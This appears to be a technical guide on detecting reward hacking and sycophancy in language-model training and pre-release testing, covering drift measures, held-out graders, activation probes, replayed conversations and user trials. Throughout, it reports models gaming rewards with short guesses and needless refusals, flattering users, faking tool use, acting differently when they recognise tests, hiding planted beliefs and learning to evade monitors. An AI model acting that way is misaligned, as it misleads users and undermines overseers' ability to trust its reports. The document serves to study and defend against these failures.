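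A high count is not a warning in itself, because the count may be high before training starts. Before any training, 64% of the programs that Qwen3-1.7B wrote for Li and colleagues stopped within 3 milliseconds, and training on correctness alone halved that share. It is more useful to compare the count with that of the starting model and, if the developer can afford one, a run on the primary reward alone. The count can also rise while the model gets better at the task, as it did when the smaller Qwen3 model, trained with the gated rule, gave brief answers to problems it couldn't solve. And if the primary score comes from a reward model that scores flattery highly, a flattering answer will count as a success on every reward.

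Logging the share of groups with no correct response also helps. If that share keeps growing, the model may have trouble recovering even after someone fixes the reward.

### Length and variety

Response length is just as easy to record. Yuan and colleagues saw it drop sharply as the shortcut spread. It can also reveal a failure that barely affects accuracy, as with the Llama model that lost only three points but typically answered in eight tokens.

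However, average length can mislead. Qwen3-4B averaged 310 tokens after training on correctness alone, but a model that wrote 9 tokens half the time and 611 the other half would have the same average. The median would distinguish the two models, and the whole distribution would do so better. Shorter responses may also be an improvement, and a shortcut such as a minus sign barely changes the length.

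Measuring how much a model's answers vary can help detect some of these cases. For example, the Qwen3-4B model that learned to guess in nine tokens kept repeating its guesses, so extra attempts hardly helped it. GRPO already samples several responses to each prompt, so a developer can count the different final answers in each group without generating more.

A model that has mastered a problem will also repeat itself, so the count of repeated responses is most informative among wrong answers. Repetition across different prompts is more suspicious. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images and tracked refusals of 20 tokens or fewer, which catches a model that has learned to give the same apology whatever the question.

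### The gap between the reward and a held-out grader

These measurements help little if the scores are wrong. A held-out grader, which plays no part in training, can check them by scoring the same responses independently, but this requires running another model or paying people to grade.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two scores diverge. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising during optimisation, while the large model's score peaked and then fell.

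Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Under reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the formula

score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model, and a larger β means an earlier fall. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and disappears at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start. The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The formula there was d × (α − β × d), so the gain disappears at twice the distance of the peak. They chose this second formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

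*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a follow-up study, examined methods that train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the grader, it found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

These curves fall gradually, which would give a developer time to notice. But Yuan and colleagues' model lost most of its accuracy in about five steps, so a grader that runs only every few hundred steps could miss the drop as it happened.

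It would be cheaper to skip the grader and stop at a fixed KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can usefully move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise this limit, and the policy may fit the reward model's mistakes. Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful range of K by only about 2.3.

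The predicted shape closely matched experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but those experiments selected or reweighted responses instead of using reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. A KL limit that is right for one method could be badly wrong for another, so it can't replace the grader.

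A growing gap between the two scores does not by itself mean that the model is getting worse. Suppose the training score equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, quality then rises by half a point for each extra point of training score, so the gap widens while the model improves. A fall in the held-out score is the real warning, but it won't appear if the grader overrates flattery as the reward model does.

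### Which responses gained the reward

The average held-out score can also rise while many individual answers get worse. Yao and colleagues examined this in models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, judged the responses before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers defined four measures:

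- *reward-oracle gap*: the judge's average score for the trained model's responses minus its average for the starting model's, on a scale from 0 to 10
- *worse rate*: the share of prompts on which the judge's score fell
- *hacking rate*: the share of trained responses that the judge classified as hacking, such as a needless refusal
- *newly rewarded failure rate*: the hacking rate among only those prompts where the training reward scored the trained response above the starting model's

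The reward-oracle gap does not include the training reward, despite its name, so it has to be read alongside the reward curve. The warning sign is a negative gap while the reward is rising.

The researchers compared an outcome-only reward, which checked little more than whether the model had refused, with an answer-aware reward, which also checked the wording against a reference answer.

| Model size | Hacking rate, outcome-only | Hacking rate, answer-aware | Reward-oracle gap, answer-aware | Worse rate, answer-aware |
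|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

The answer-aware reward improved the average at every model size but made at least a quarter of the answers worse. With the outcome-only reward, the gap was negative, at −0.98 for the smallest model and −0.64 for the largest.

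A simple calculation would have shown in advance that the outcome-only reward gave a model more points for refusing every prompt than for answering every prompt. The reward was 3 points for refusing a risky prompt and −3 for answering it, and −1.5 for refusing a harmless prompt and 1.5 for answering it. Of the 649 training prompts, 234 were risky, so a model that refused everything would average about 0.12 points per prompt, and one that answered everything would average about −0.12.

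The newly rewarded failure rate is the share of hacks among the responses whose reward went up. Suppose a trained model hacks on 300 of 1,000 prompts, a rate of 30%. If its reward went up on 500 of the 1,000 prompts, and 200 of those 500 responses are hacks, the newly rewarded failure rate is 40%. Hacks are then more common among the responses whose reward went up than among all responses. Yao and colleagues found this pattern with both rewards, in the smallest and the largest models.

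They conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The outcome-only results make that plausible, but the measure doesn't establish it because it doesn't account for whether the starting model failed on the same prompt. If the starting model had already needlessly refused 120 of those 200 prompts, only 80 of the failures would be new. A developer can correct for this by having the judge classify the starting model's responses as well.

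In the paired comparison, the judge was also told which response came from the trained model and saw the two in a fixed order, so a bias for or against "trained" answers could have shifted the gap. A developer should hide the labels and shuffle the order.

### Training briefly on one channel at a time

When a run combines several rewards, it can be hard to tell which one produced a new behaviour. The trial runs that Li and colleagues used to choose TAG's primary reward avoid this problem because each trained a separate copy of the starting model on a single channel. Each trial lasted 300 steps with an eighth of the usual batch size, so it needed about 7.5% as many samples as a full run.

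The researchers measured how far each copy had moved:

drift = average KL(trial model ‖ starting model) per response ÷ average number of tokens per response

To estimate the KL divergence per token between the trial model and the starting model, a developer samples responses from the trial model. For each token, the developer divides its probability under the trial model by its probability under the starting model and takes the logarithm of the result. The estimate is the average of these logarithms over all the tokens.

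The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters. The measure used here is the *reverse* divergence, which puts the trial model first and uses responses sampled from it. The *forward* divergence puts the starting model first and uses that model's responses instead. Suppose training raises a shortcut's probability from one in a million to 5% and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. The forward divergence is only about 0.05, because the starting model almost never produces the shortcut, while the reverse divergence is about 0.49. If the shortcut had started at one in a billion, the reverse divergence would be 0.84 and the forward divergence would still be 0.05.

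The reverse divergence worked much better for finding new shortcuts, but the forward divergence is better at detecting behaviour that the model has lost, so both are worth recording. The table shows how many times further each auxiliary trial drifted than the matching correctness trial.

| Auxiliary reward | Qwen3-1.7B, reverse | Qwen3-1.7B, forward | Qwen3-4B, reverse | Qwen3-4B, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
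| Brevity | 12.0 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Negative answer | 23.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Speed | 11.9 | 5.2 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| Immediate exit | 16.2 | 5.2 | 20.6 | 13.2 |

In reverse KL, the auxiliary trials drifted 2.8 to 23 times further. Li and colleagues divide by length so that short and long responses are comparable, which is reasonable, but the brevity result depends heavily on that choice. On Qwen3-4B, drift per token was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. If the trial responses were about as long as those from the full runs, at 9 and 310 tokens, the totals per response would be roughly 38 and 313, and correctness would appear to have moved the model much further.

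A flawed reward can cause little drift if it reinforces a bad habit the model already has. In Li and colleagues' three-action model, a trial that ends up always choosing one action has a reverse KL divergence of −ln(p), where p is the action's starting probability. By this formula, if a model flatters people in 40% of its answers, a reward that makes it flatter them in every answer produces a divergence of only 0.92, while a reward for correct solutions that the model finds 5% of the time produces 3.0. A developer who judged by drift alone would trust the flattery reward more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward, and they tested the method only on auxiliary rewards they had designed themselves.

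The trial models are useful even without the drift figure. A developer can score each one on all the other channels and read a few dozen of its responses. If the model from the brevity trial answers with bare guesses, the developer needs no further statistics to see that the brevity reward can be gamed.

### Auditing what each channel favours

Trial runs show what a channel encourages overall. To find out whether it favours a particular trait, such as praise, length or a confident tone, a developer can test it directly, in much the same way that OpenAI compared responses with and without "goblin". This takes little computing but a good deal of careful preparation:

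1. Choose a trait and collect prompts from the parts of the product where it might matter.
2. For each prompt, prepare two responses that differ in the trait and as little else as possible.
3. Score both responses on every channel, and record how often and by how much each channel prefers the one with the trait.
4. Multiply each difference by the channel's weight and compare the result with the usual spread of rewards within a group, because GRPO magnifies small differences when the other scores are equal.
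5. Have people or a held-out grader judge whether the trait improves the answer.

The warning sign is a reward channel that consistently gives higher scores to answers with a trait that doesn't make them better. With 400 pairs, a channel unaffected by the trait would score the answer that has it higher in about 45% to 55% of them, so a result of 60% would be unlikely to be due to chance.

Such an audit could find a flaw like the one in a reward used by Yao and colleagues, which gave extra credit for mentioning things visible in the image. A program matched these mentions against a list of about 19 items. If two responses needlessly refuse a harmless question in the same words, but one also names five listed objects, that one gains 0.5 × 1.5 × √(5 ÷ 19), or about 0.38 points, and loses only about 0.05 for the added words, even though it is no more useful. Models trained with this extra credit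 had hacking rates 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher than those trained without it. Each difference is small for a test of 320 prompts, but the rate was higher at all four model sizes.

Preparing the pairs is the hardest part. Pairs taken from real rollouts differ in many ways, so a reward model's apparent preference for long answers may be a preference for informative ones. Gao and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn to use length as a sign of quality for this reason, and that choosing longer answers then stops improving quality. Edited pairs avoid this problem but may carry traces of the editing, so having the same editor rewrite both responses is safer. Testing several amounts of a trait also helps, because a second paragraph may improve an answer when a tenth does not.

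An audit finds only the traits somebody thought to test. It should also cover different kinds of users, since a channel may reward praise only when the conversation suggests the user wants it.

### Readings from inside the model

The most demanding measurements use a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier meant to recognise a behaviour from these numbers. A simpler method takes the average activations for responses that show a trait, subtracts the average for responses that don't, and treats the difference as a direction. How far a new response's activations lie along that direction gives an estimate of how strongly the response shows the trait. Anthropic's *persona vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) are directions of this kind for traits such as sycophancy.

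A developer could run the same prompts through every checkpoint and watch for activations rising along the sycophancy direction, perhaps before flattery becomes obvious in the answers. Most of the evidence here concerns *steering*, which means changing a model's activations to alter its behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues as showing that steering can control sycophancy. It also compares a direction made specifically to reduce sycophancy with directions for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The role directions achieved 68% of the specific direction's reduction on a Gemma model and 98% on a Qwen model, although they were not closely aligned with it. If several directions can change sycophancy, a monitor that follows only one might miss an increase.

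*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor for reward hacking itself. The researchers trained it only on models fine-tuned with either no examples of hacking or only examples of hacking, then tested it on models whose training data contained 5% to 90% such examples. This is a sensible test because a model in the middle of a real run would rarely be at either extreme. But these models learned to hack by copying examples, and a shortcut discovered through reinforcement learning may look different inside the network.

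Probe readings can also change because the model has started to write different text. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) controls for this by showing every checkpoint the same tasks and candidate solutions. Its probes track whether the model judges a solution to be correct, whether it expects the solution to earn the training reward, and whether it reasons about exploiting the grader. The paper reports that these measures, taken on the training task, predicted misbehaviour on other tasks across checkpoints. The measures and the misbehaviour could both increase just because training goes on, so comparing separate runs at the same stage would be a stronger test.

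Any monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses one that wrongly flags 5% of honest responses. If 1% of responses are hacks, a monitor with this threshold that catches 90% of them would flag 5.9% of all responses, and only about 15% of those flags would be right. If 20% are hacks, it would flag 22% of responses, and about 82% of the flags would be right. Early in a run, while hacks are still rare, a steady rise in the share of flagged responses above 5% is therefore more informative than any single flag.

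The researchers also used their monitors to intervene in training. Penalising responses that a probe flags makes the probe another reward, and the model may learn to avoid the flag while keeping the behaviour. At least one probe should stay out of the reward so that developers can check whether this has happened.

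## Which tests of behaviour would catch it before release?

Once training ends, the model stops changing and the developer can test the version it may release. But a test catches a shortcut only if its prompts include cases where the shortcut and good behaviour lead to different answers. GPT-4o's sycophantic update passed a review that had no test for sycophancy.

### Working backwards from the rewards

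For each reward used in training, a developer can write down the easiest way to earn it, then look for prompts where this shortcut and good work produce different responses. For example, a model that agrees with everything looks honest whenever the user is right, so prompts in which the user is wrong are a better test.

| Reward | Cheapest way to earn it | Prompts that expose it | What to count |
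|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Answer without working | Problems that need several steps | Short wrong answers |
| Safety, scored by refusals | Refuse anything that sounds risky | Harmless questions with alarming words | Needless refusals |
| Human preference | Write at length and sound certain | Questions with a one-line answer or no known answer | Padding and unsupported claims |
| Use of a search tool | Call the tool without looking anything up | Questions that need current facts | Calls that find nothing relevant |
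| Thumbs-up | Agree and praise | Mistaken users and bad plans | Endorsements of errors |

The same shortcut can raise both the reward and the test score. Long answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI grades against checklists, because they have more chances to satisfy an item. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), that model's safety report, therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, so its score drops from 64.2 to 50.9, which moves it from first to last among the five models listed.

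### Testing for flattery

In the simplest test, the developer asks the same question twice and changes only the user's opinion. One user says a business plan looks strong and another says it looks weak, but the plan is identical. The measure is

swing = share of plans endorsed for hopeful users − share endorsed for doubtful users

Suppose the old model endorses 70% of plans for hopeful users and 60% for doubtful ones, and the new model endorses 85% and 45%. Averaged over the two groups, both models endorse 65% of plans, but the gap between the groups has grown from 10 points to 40.

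The swing won't show whether a model has become more lenient with everyone. To detect this, the developer can take a dispute in which one person was clearly at fault and present the same facts to the model in the first person from each side. If the model tells both people they did nothing wrong, it has flattered the one at fault.

Single questions also don't show what happens when a user persists. To test this, a developer can have a simulated user repeat a false claim for ten turns, with growing irritation but no new evidence, and record when the model gives in. A model with a 3% chance of giving in at each turn will fail 3% of one-turn tests, but it will give in during about 26% of ten-turn conversations. The test also needs conversations in which the user is right and the model is wrong, because otherwise a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score.

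*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots over many turns, found that conversations with almost the same overall level of a behaviour could develop very differently, which is a reason to record every turn.

The developer should also test how the model responds when a user seeks approval for a harmful plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine because they feel better. Each harmful plan needs a sound one to compare it with, written in the same tone, such as stopping the medicine on a doctor's advice. The judge records whether the answer endorses the plan and whether it mentions the main risk. A warm answer that also explains the danger should pass.

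Testers should run every prompt with several kinds of user, including some whose messages or stored memories suggest they depend on the chatbot and want reassurance. Otherwise the test could miss a model that flatters only the users who reward it.

### What to compare with, and who should judge

The developer should run the previous model on the same prompts to see whether the update made anything worse. This comparison doesn't show whether either model is good enough. GG, the version OpenAI restored after withdrawing its April 2025 update, was sycophantic too, so a candidate that matched it would have passed. The developer therefore also needs a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the previous model's results.

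The grader used in a behavioural test should have had no part in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. It then reports a large fall in sycophancy, without saying whether the test used a different grader. If the grader was the same, some of the fall could be due to the model switching to flattery that the grader doesn't recognise.

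Even an independent judge makes mistakes, which tend to hide differences between models. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest answers and misses 20% of flattering ones. If flattery doubles from 4% to 8% of answers, the share the judge flags rises only from 8% to 11%. Detecting that rise takes about 1,500 answers from each model, compared with about 550 if the judge were perfect. The developer can estimate the judge's error rates by having people grade a few hundred of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them.

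### How many responses a test needs

Suppose a behaviour appears in a share p₁ of the old model's responses and p₂ of the new model's. The number of responses needed from each model is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 is for a test with 5% significance and 80% power. The test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the models are the same, and detects a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time.

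| Change | Responses needed from each model |
|---|---|
| Messages containing "bye", from 0.72% to 2.0% | About 1,300 |
| Endorsement of bad plans, from 30% to 35% | About 1,400 |
| Users' reactions, from 0.1% to 0.128% | About 228,000 |

Meta saw changes of the sizes shown in the first and last rows. A modest test before release could have found the extra goodbyes, but only a large trial with real users could have detected the 28% gain in hearts.

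Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed further, because only the prompts on which they differ matter. Suppose the new model endorses a bad plan that the old one rejected on 8% of prompts, and does the reverse on 3%. The net rise is still five points, but about 340 prompts are enough to detect it. The prompts need to be distinct, since 1,300 responses to the same ten questions mostly measure behaviour on those ten questions.

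Small groups of users are harder to cover. If 2% of conversations come from a vulnerable group, the developer needs 149 random conversations for a 95% chance of including even one:

1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95

If the model misbehaves in only half of that group's conversations, the number of conversations needed doubles to 299. One example is also too few to estimate a rate, and collecting 50 conversations from the group would take about 2,500 random ones. It's more efficient to write prompts for the group and adjust for its size afterwards.

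### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

Since the GPT-4o episode, both companies have published comparisons of sycophancy between their models.

| Model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fast version | GPT-4o | Score on fixed prompts fell from 0.145 to 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | GPT-4o | Score on fixed prompts fell from 0.145 to 0.040 |
| GPT-5, fast version | GPT-4o | In live use, 69% less for free users and 75% less for paying users |
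| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Half the rate in relationship guidance |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | "Markedly improved" |
| Claude Opus 5 | Three recent Claude models | Similar or lower |

For the fast version of GPT-5, sycophancy fell by 64% on the fixed prompts, close to the fall in a random sample of live answers from early A/B tests. The fixed prompts therefore gave a fair idea of the change in real use, although if the same grader scored both sets of answers, it could miss the same problems in each. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an outside study, also found less sycophancy in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, but it still found substantial levels of harmful behaviour in updated models.

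Anthropic added relationship guidance to the training data for Opus 4.7, and sycophancy fell in other subjects too. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the newest model in the table, Opus 5 gave in more often than Sonnet 5 or Mythos Preview when a user insisted on a false claim that contradicted the model's knowledge, but less often than other recent models.

A developer can also overcorrect. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was slightly more likely than its predecessor to be too discouraging or moralising, and that Opus 5 was slightly more condescending than earlier models. This is another reason to include sound plans in the test.

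Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a harder test based on conversations that users had sent in as feedback. Anthropic picked conversations in which the user seemed disconnected from reality and Claude had been sycophantic, then had newer models rewrite 260 of the replies. Earlier replies might already have validated the user's beliefs, in which case the new model had to change course partway through the conversation.

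Anthropic reports that once a conversation had gone wrong, Opus 4.5 replied appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. In simulated conversations, the same three models had scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. A developer who looked only at the simulated conversations would have missed how poorly the models recovered.

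Haiku 4.5 did best because Anthropic had trained it to push back, which sometimes made it harsh. Opus 4.5 had similar training plus adjustments to make it less harsh, and Anthropic thinks these adjustments may explain its lower score. Making the model less harsh may have also made it push back less, which a developer can see only by measuring both.

### Letting a model do the probing

Writing long conversations by hand is slow, so developers have other models generate them. In Anthropic's automated audit, an investigator model receives a short description of a scenario and plays the user. It can also set the system prompt, invent tool results, and rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A separate judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen qualities, including sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition.

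Anthropic ran about 3,200 of these investigations on Opus 5, running each of roughly 1,600 scenarios twice. It says it tries to avoid overlap between these tests and its training. The judge scores every transcript on every quality that could apply, so a conversation about company accounts also gets a sycophancy score. The average score therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models.

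Petri is an open-source version of this method that works with models from any developer. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used it to run 362 investigations per model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as investigators. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored the transcripts, and the final score was the average of the three. Averaging limits the effect of any bias a judge has towards its own developer's models, but all three could still overlook the same kind of flattery.

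Developers can also test each other's models. In 2025 Anthropic used its auditing agent to test several OpenAI models and had some concern about sycophancy and misuse in all of them except o3, a reasoning model.

These tests work best when the simulated user reacts to what the model writes. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm use such a user in long conversations, and the grader checks every reply. A test that grades only the last reply would pass a model that encouraged a delusion for nine turns and then recommended a doctor.

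### Replaying real conversations

A company with a product can use its own traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the candidate write the next reply.
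3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count the known kinds, which gives a forecast of how often each will occur after release.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

The researchers applied the method to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. In 13 cases where the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 12 times. Using OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts gave the right direction seven times. But for GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

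The largest forecasting error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product.

For sycophancy, the main weakness is that the candidate writes only one reply, in a conversation that another model has shaped. It might recover well from its predecessor's flattery but still mislead a new user over ten turns. Using several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary trials, but it may help with behaviour that builds up gradually.

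Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat to track 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The list includes emotional reliance but not sycophancy, which a developer worried about flattery would have to add.

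They also ranked models from four companies by how often a judge found any fault in their replies to WildChat prompts. For 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97), but Sheahan and Carroll point out that both methods may be measuring general quality. If so, a good overall rank is weak evidence that a model isn't sycophantic.

### When the model recognises a test

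A model that behaves better during tests could pass them all and then flatter real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as coming from tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a particular file.

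A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. But when Apollo Research compared samples from the same test scenario, awareness had no consistent link with deception. Anthropic says Sonnet 5's internal activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

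Opus 5 was less likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested. Anthropic doesn't know why, and its measurements inside the model found cases in which Opus 5 seemed to be considering a grader without mentioning one. A developer therefore can't rely on the model's written reasoning to show whether it has recognised a test. A more direct check is to run each scenario twice, worded once like an exam and once like a real message. If the model flatters users more in the realistic version, the developer should distrust the scores from the exam version.

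### Shortcuts nobody thought of

No developer would have included mentioning goblins in a list of shortcuts to test for. OpenAI says the habit didn't show up as a failed evaluation or a spike in a training metric, and its employees and users noticed it first. A developer could look for unexpected habits by comparing how often every word appears in the old and new models' answers to the same prompts. "Goblin" would probably have stood out in that comparison.

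*Diff Mining* (2026) makes a similar comparison using the scores that two versions of a model give to possible next tokens. One of its test cases comes from a 2025 auditing exercise at Anthropic, in which researchers tried to discover what a specially trained model was hiding. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, for example that they favour recipes containing chocolate even when it doesn't belong. It had also been trained to hide those beliefs.

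The tokens that stood out in the comparison included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language from another of the beliefs. "AI" also ranked high, which pointed to the beliefs' common theme. This kind of tool suits developers because they have both versions of the model. But with 52 planted beliefs, there were many chances of a match, and a general tendency to validate people may not show up in any particular word.

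Developers can also look in training records. For Opus 5, Anthropic had other Claude models summarise about 1.5 million training episodes and read roughly 400 in full. The clearest problem was that the model stated answers confidently after reasoning that didn't support them. In one case it guessed the answer to a visual puzzle in its reasoning, then described an analysis it had never done. One would expect this from a reward that checks only the final answer, although Anthropic doesn't trace it to a particular reward.

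The developer can also test whether a monitor catches types of misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.5 rates misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4, using written descriptions of known types. OpenAI removed one description at a time and checked whether the monitor still caught examples of that type. Of the examples normally rated 3, 95% still got at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. Human reviewers mostly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed more than half of these examples. The same test would work for a sycophancy judge.

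### Finding the reward responsible

When a test finds a problem, the developer still has to work out what caused it. The clearest way is to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different reward each time, and give each version the same test.

Removing each reward in turn from the full recipe can reveal combinations that adding rewards one at a time would miss. In the earlier invented example about GPT-4o, removing either the thumbs reward or the memory feature would have restored the candid answer. With five rewards, this takes five extra runs, while testing every combination would take 32 runs in total.

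Training runs with the same recipe can also produce different models, so the developer should repeat the full recipe at least once to see how much the results vary by chance. Removing a reward gives the others more influence. To control for this, the developer can keep the reward but shuffle its scores among the responses to each prompt. The shuffled scores carry no information but still add to the total, so a fall in flattery is more likely to mean that the reward had been encouraging it.

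These runs take less compute on smaller models, but the results may not apply to larger ones. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a small weight on the minus-sign reward ruined the smaller Qwen3 model but was safe for the larger one.

### False alarms and the decision to release

Testing many behaviours produces false alarms. If a developer tests 40 independent behaviours at 5% significance and nothing has changed, on average two will appear to have changed, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the "bye" test would then need about 2,700 responses instead of 1,300. Repeating only the tests that raised an alarm, using new prompts, usually takes fewer responses. At the same threshold, a false alarm has a 5% chance of recurring in the second test.

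The developer should set the limits before seeing the results, because a bad number is easy to explain away when a launch is close. Some results should stop a release regardless of how well the model does elsewhere. If a candidate endorses dangerous medical plans more often than its predecessor, a rise in thumbs-up ratings does not make up for this and may have the same cause.

Expert testers need a way to stop a launch even when they have no measurements to support their concern, as OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode. A workable rule would let any tester pause a release until someone has turned the concern into a test and run it. A mistaken feeling that the model is "slightly off" would then delay the release by a few days. Someone whose targets don't depend on usage should make the final decision, since flattery can raise usage.

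Testers' concerns can also fail to reach the people who decide whether to release a model. Before publishing its assessment of Opus 5, Anthropic gave another of its models access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked whether the draft left out anything important. The model replied that the draft understated internal measurements of confident claims that Opus 5 later retracted, and the company revised it. A similar check on GPT-4o's update might have found the reported Slack discussion of its sycophancy. Anthropic's check was not independent, however, because the company chose both the reviewer and the records it could read.

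An approval should cover only the version that passed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested one model through the same programming interface two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from GPT-4o, writing that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Repeating the whole review for every minor update would be expensive, but developers could afford to run a few hundred paired prompts on sycophancy each time.

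## How can a trial with users measure more than a quick reaction?

Tests with prepared prompts can show that a model flatters people, but not what the flattery does to them over the following weeks. That takes real users, and developers usually study them with an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to the old model or the new one. The test estimates

effect = average outcome with the new model − average outcome with the old model

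Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike on average except for the model they use, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the cause. But the trial measures only the outcome the developer recorded, and only for as long as the trial lasted. If that outcome is thumbs-up clicks in the first week, a model trained to earn those clicks will tend to do well in the trial, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did.

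To measure anything later, the developer has to assign whole users, not single conversations, and keep each user on the same model. The analysis should then allow for similar reactions from the same person. If each user sends m prompts and reactions from one user have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the result grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Han and colleagues did not make this allowance in Meta's trial. With 50 prompts per user and a correlation of 0.05 (both figures are invented), the factor would be 3.45, and the 95% interval for the 9.7% gain in hearts would widen to between −7% and 26%.

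### Better outcomes from the same trial

The developer can start by recording outcomes that played no part in training, such as whether a program still runs a week later or whether a user comes back with the same problem. These outcomes stay independent of training only as long as nobody optimises for them. A developer who tries five versions and releases the one that scores best is optimising for that score, even if it isn't part of any reward. The winning score will also be partly luck. If all five versions were equally good, the best score would be 1.16 standard errors too high on average. The winner therefore needs a second trial with new users.

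A survey sent days or weeks after a conversation can reveal regrets that clicks don't record. The developer should invite a random sample of users, show each person one of their own earlier conversations, and ask what they did next, how it turned out and whether they would want the same answer again. A day may be long enough to judge advice about code, but advice about a family quarrel may need a month.

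*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used a delayed survey of this kind. In the study, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships and the rest about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, which means much of the first figure reflects how readily people say yes to such a question. Talking about a personal issue lowered well-being at first, but the two groups no longer differed by the second survey.

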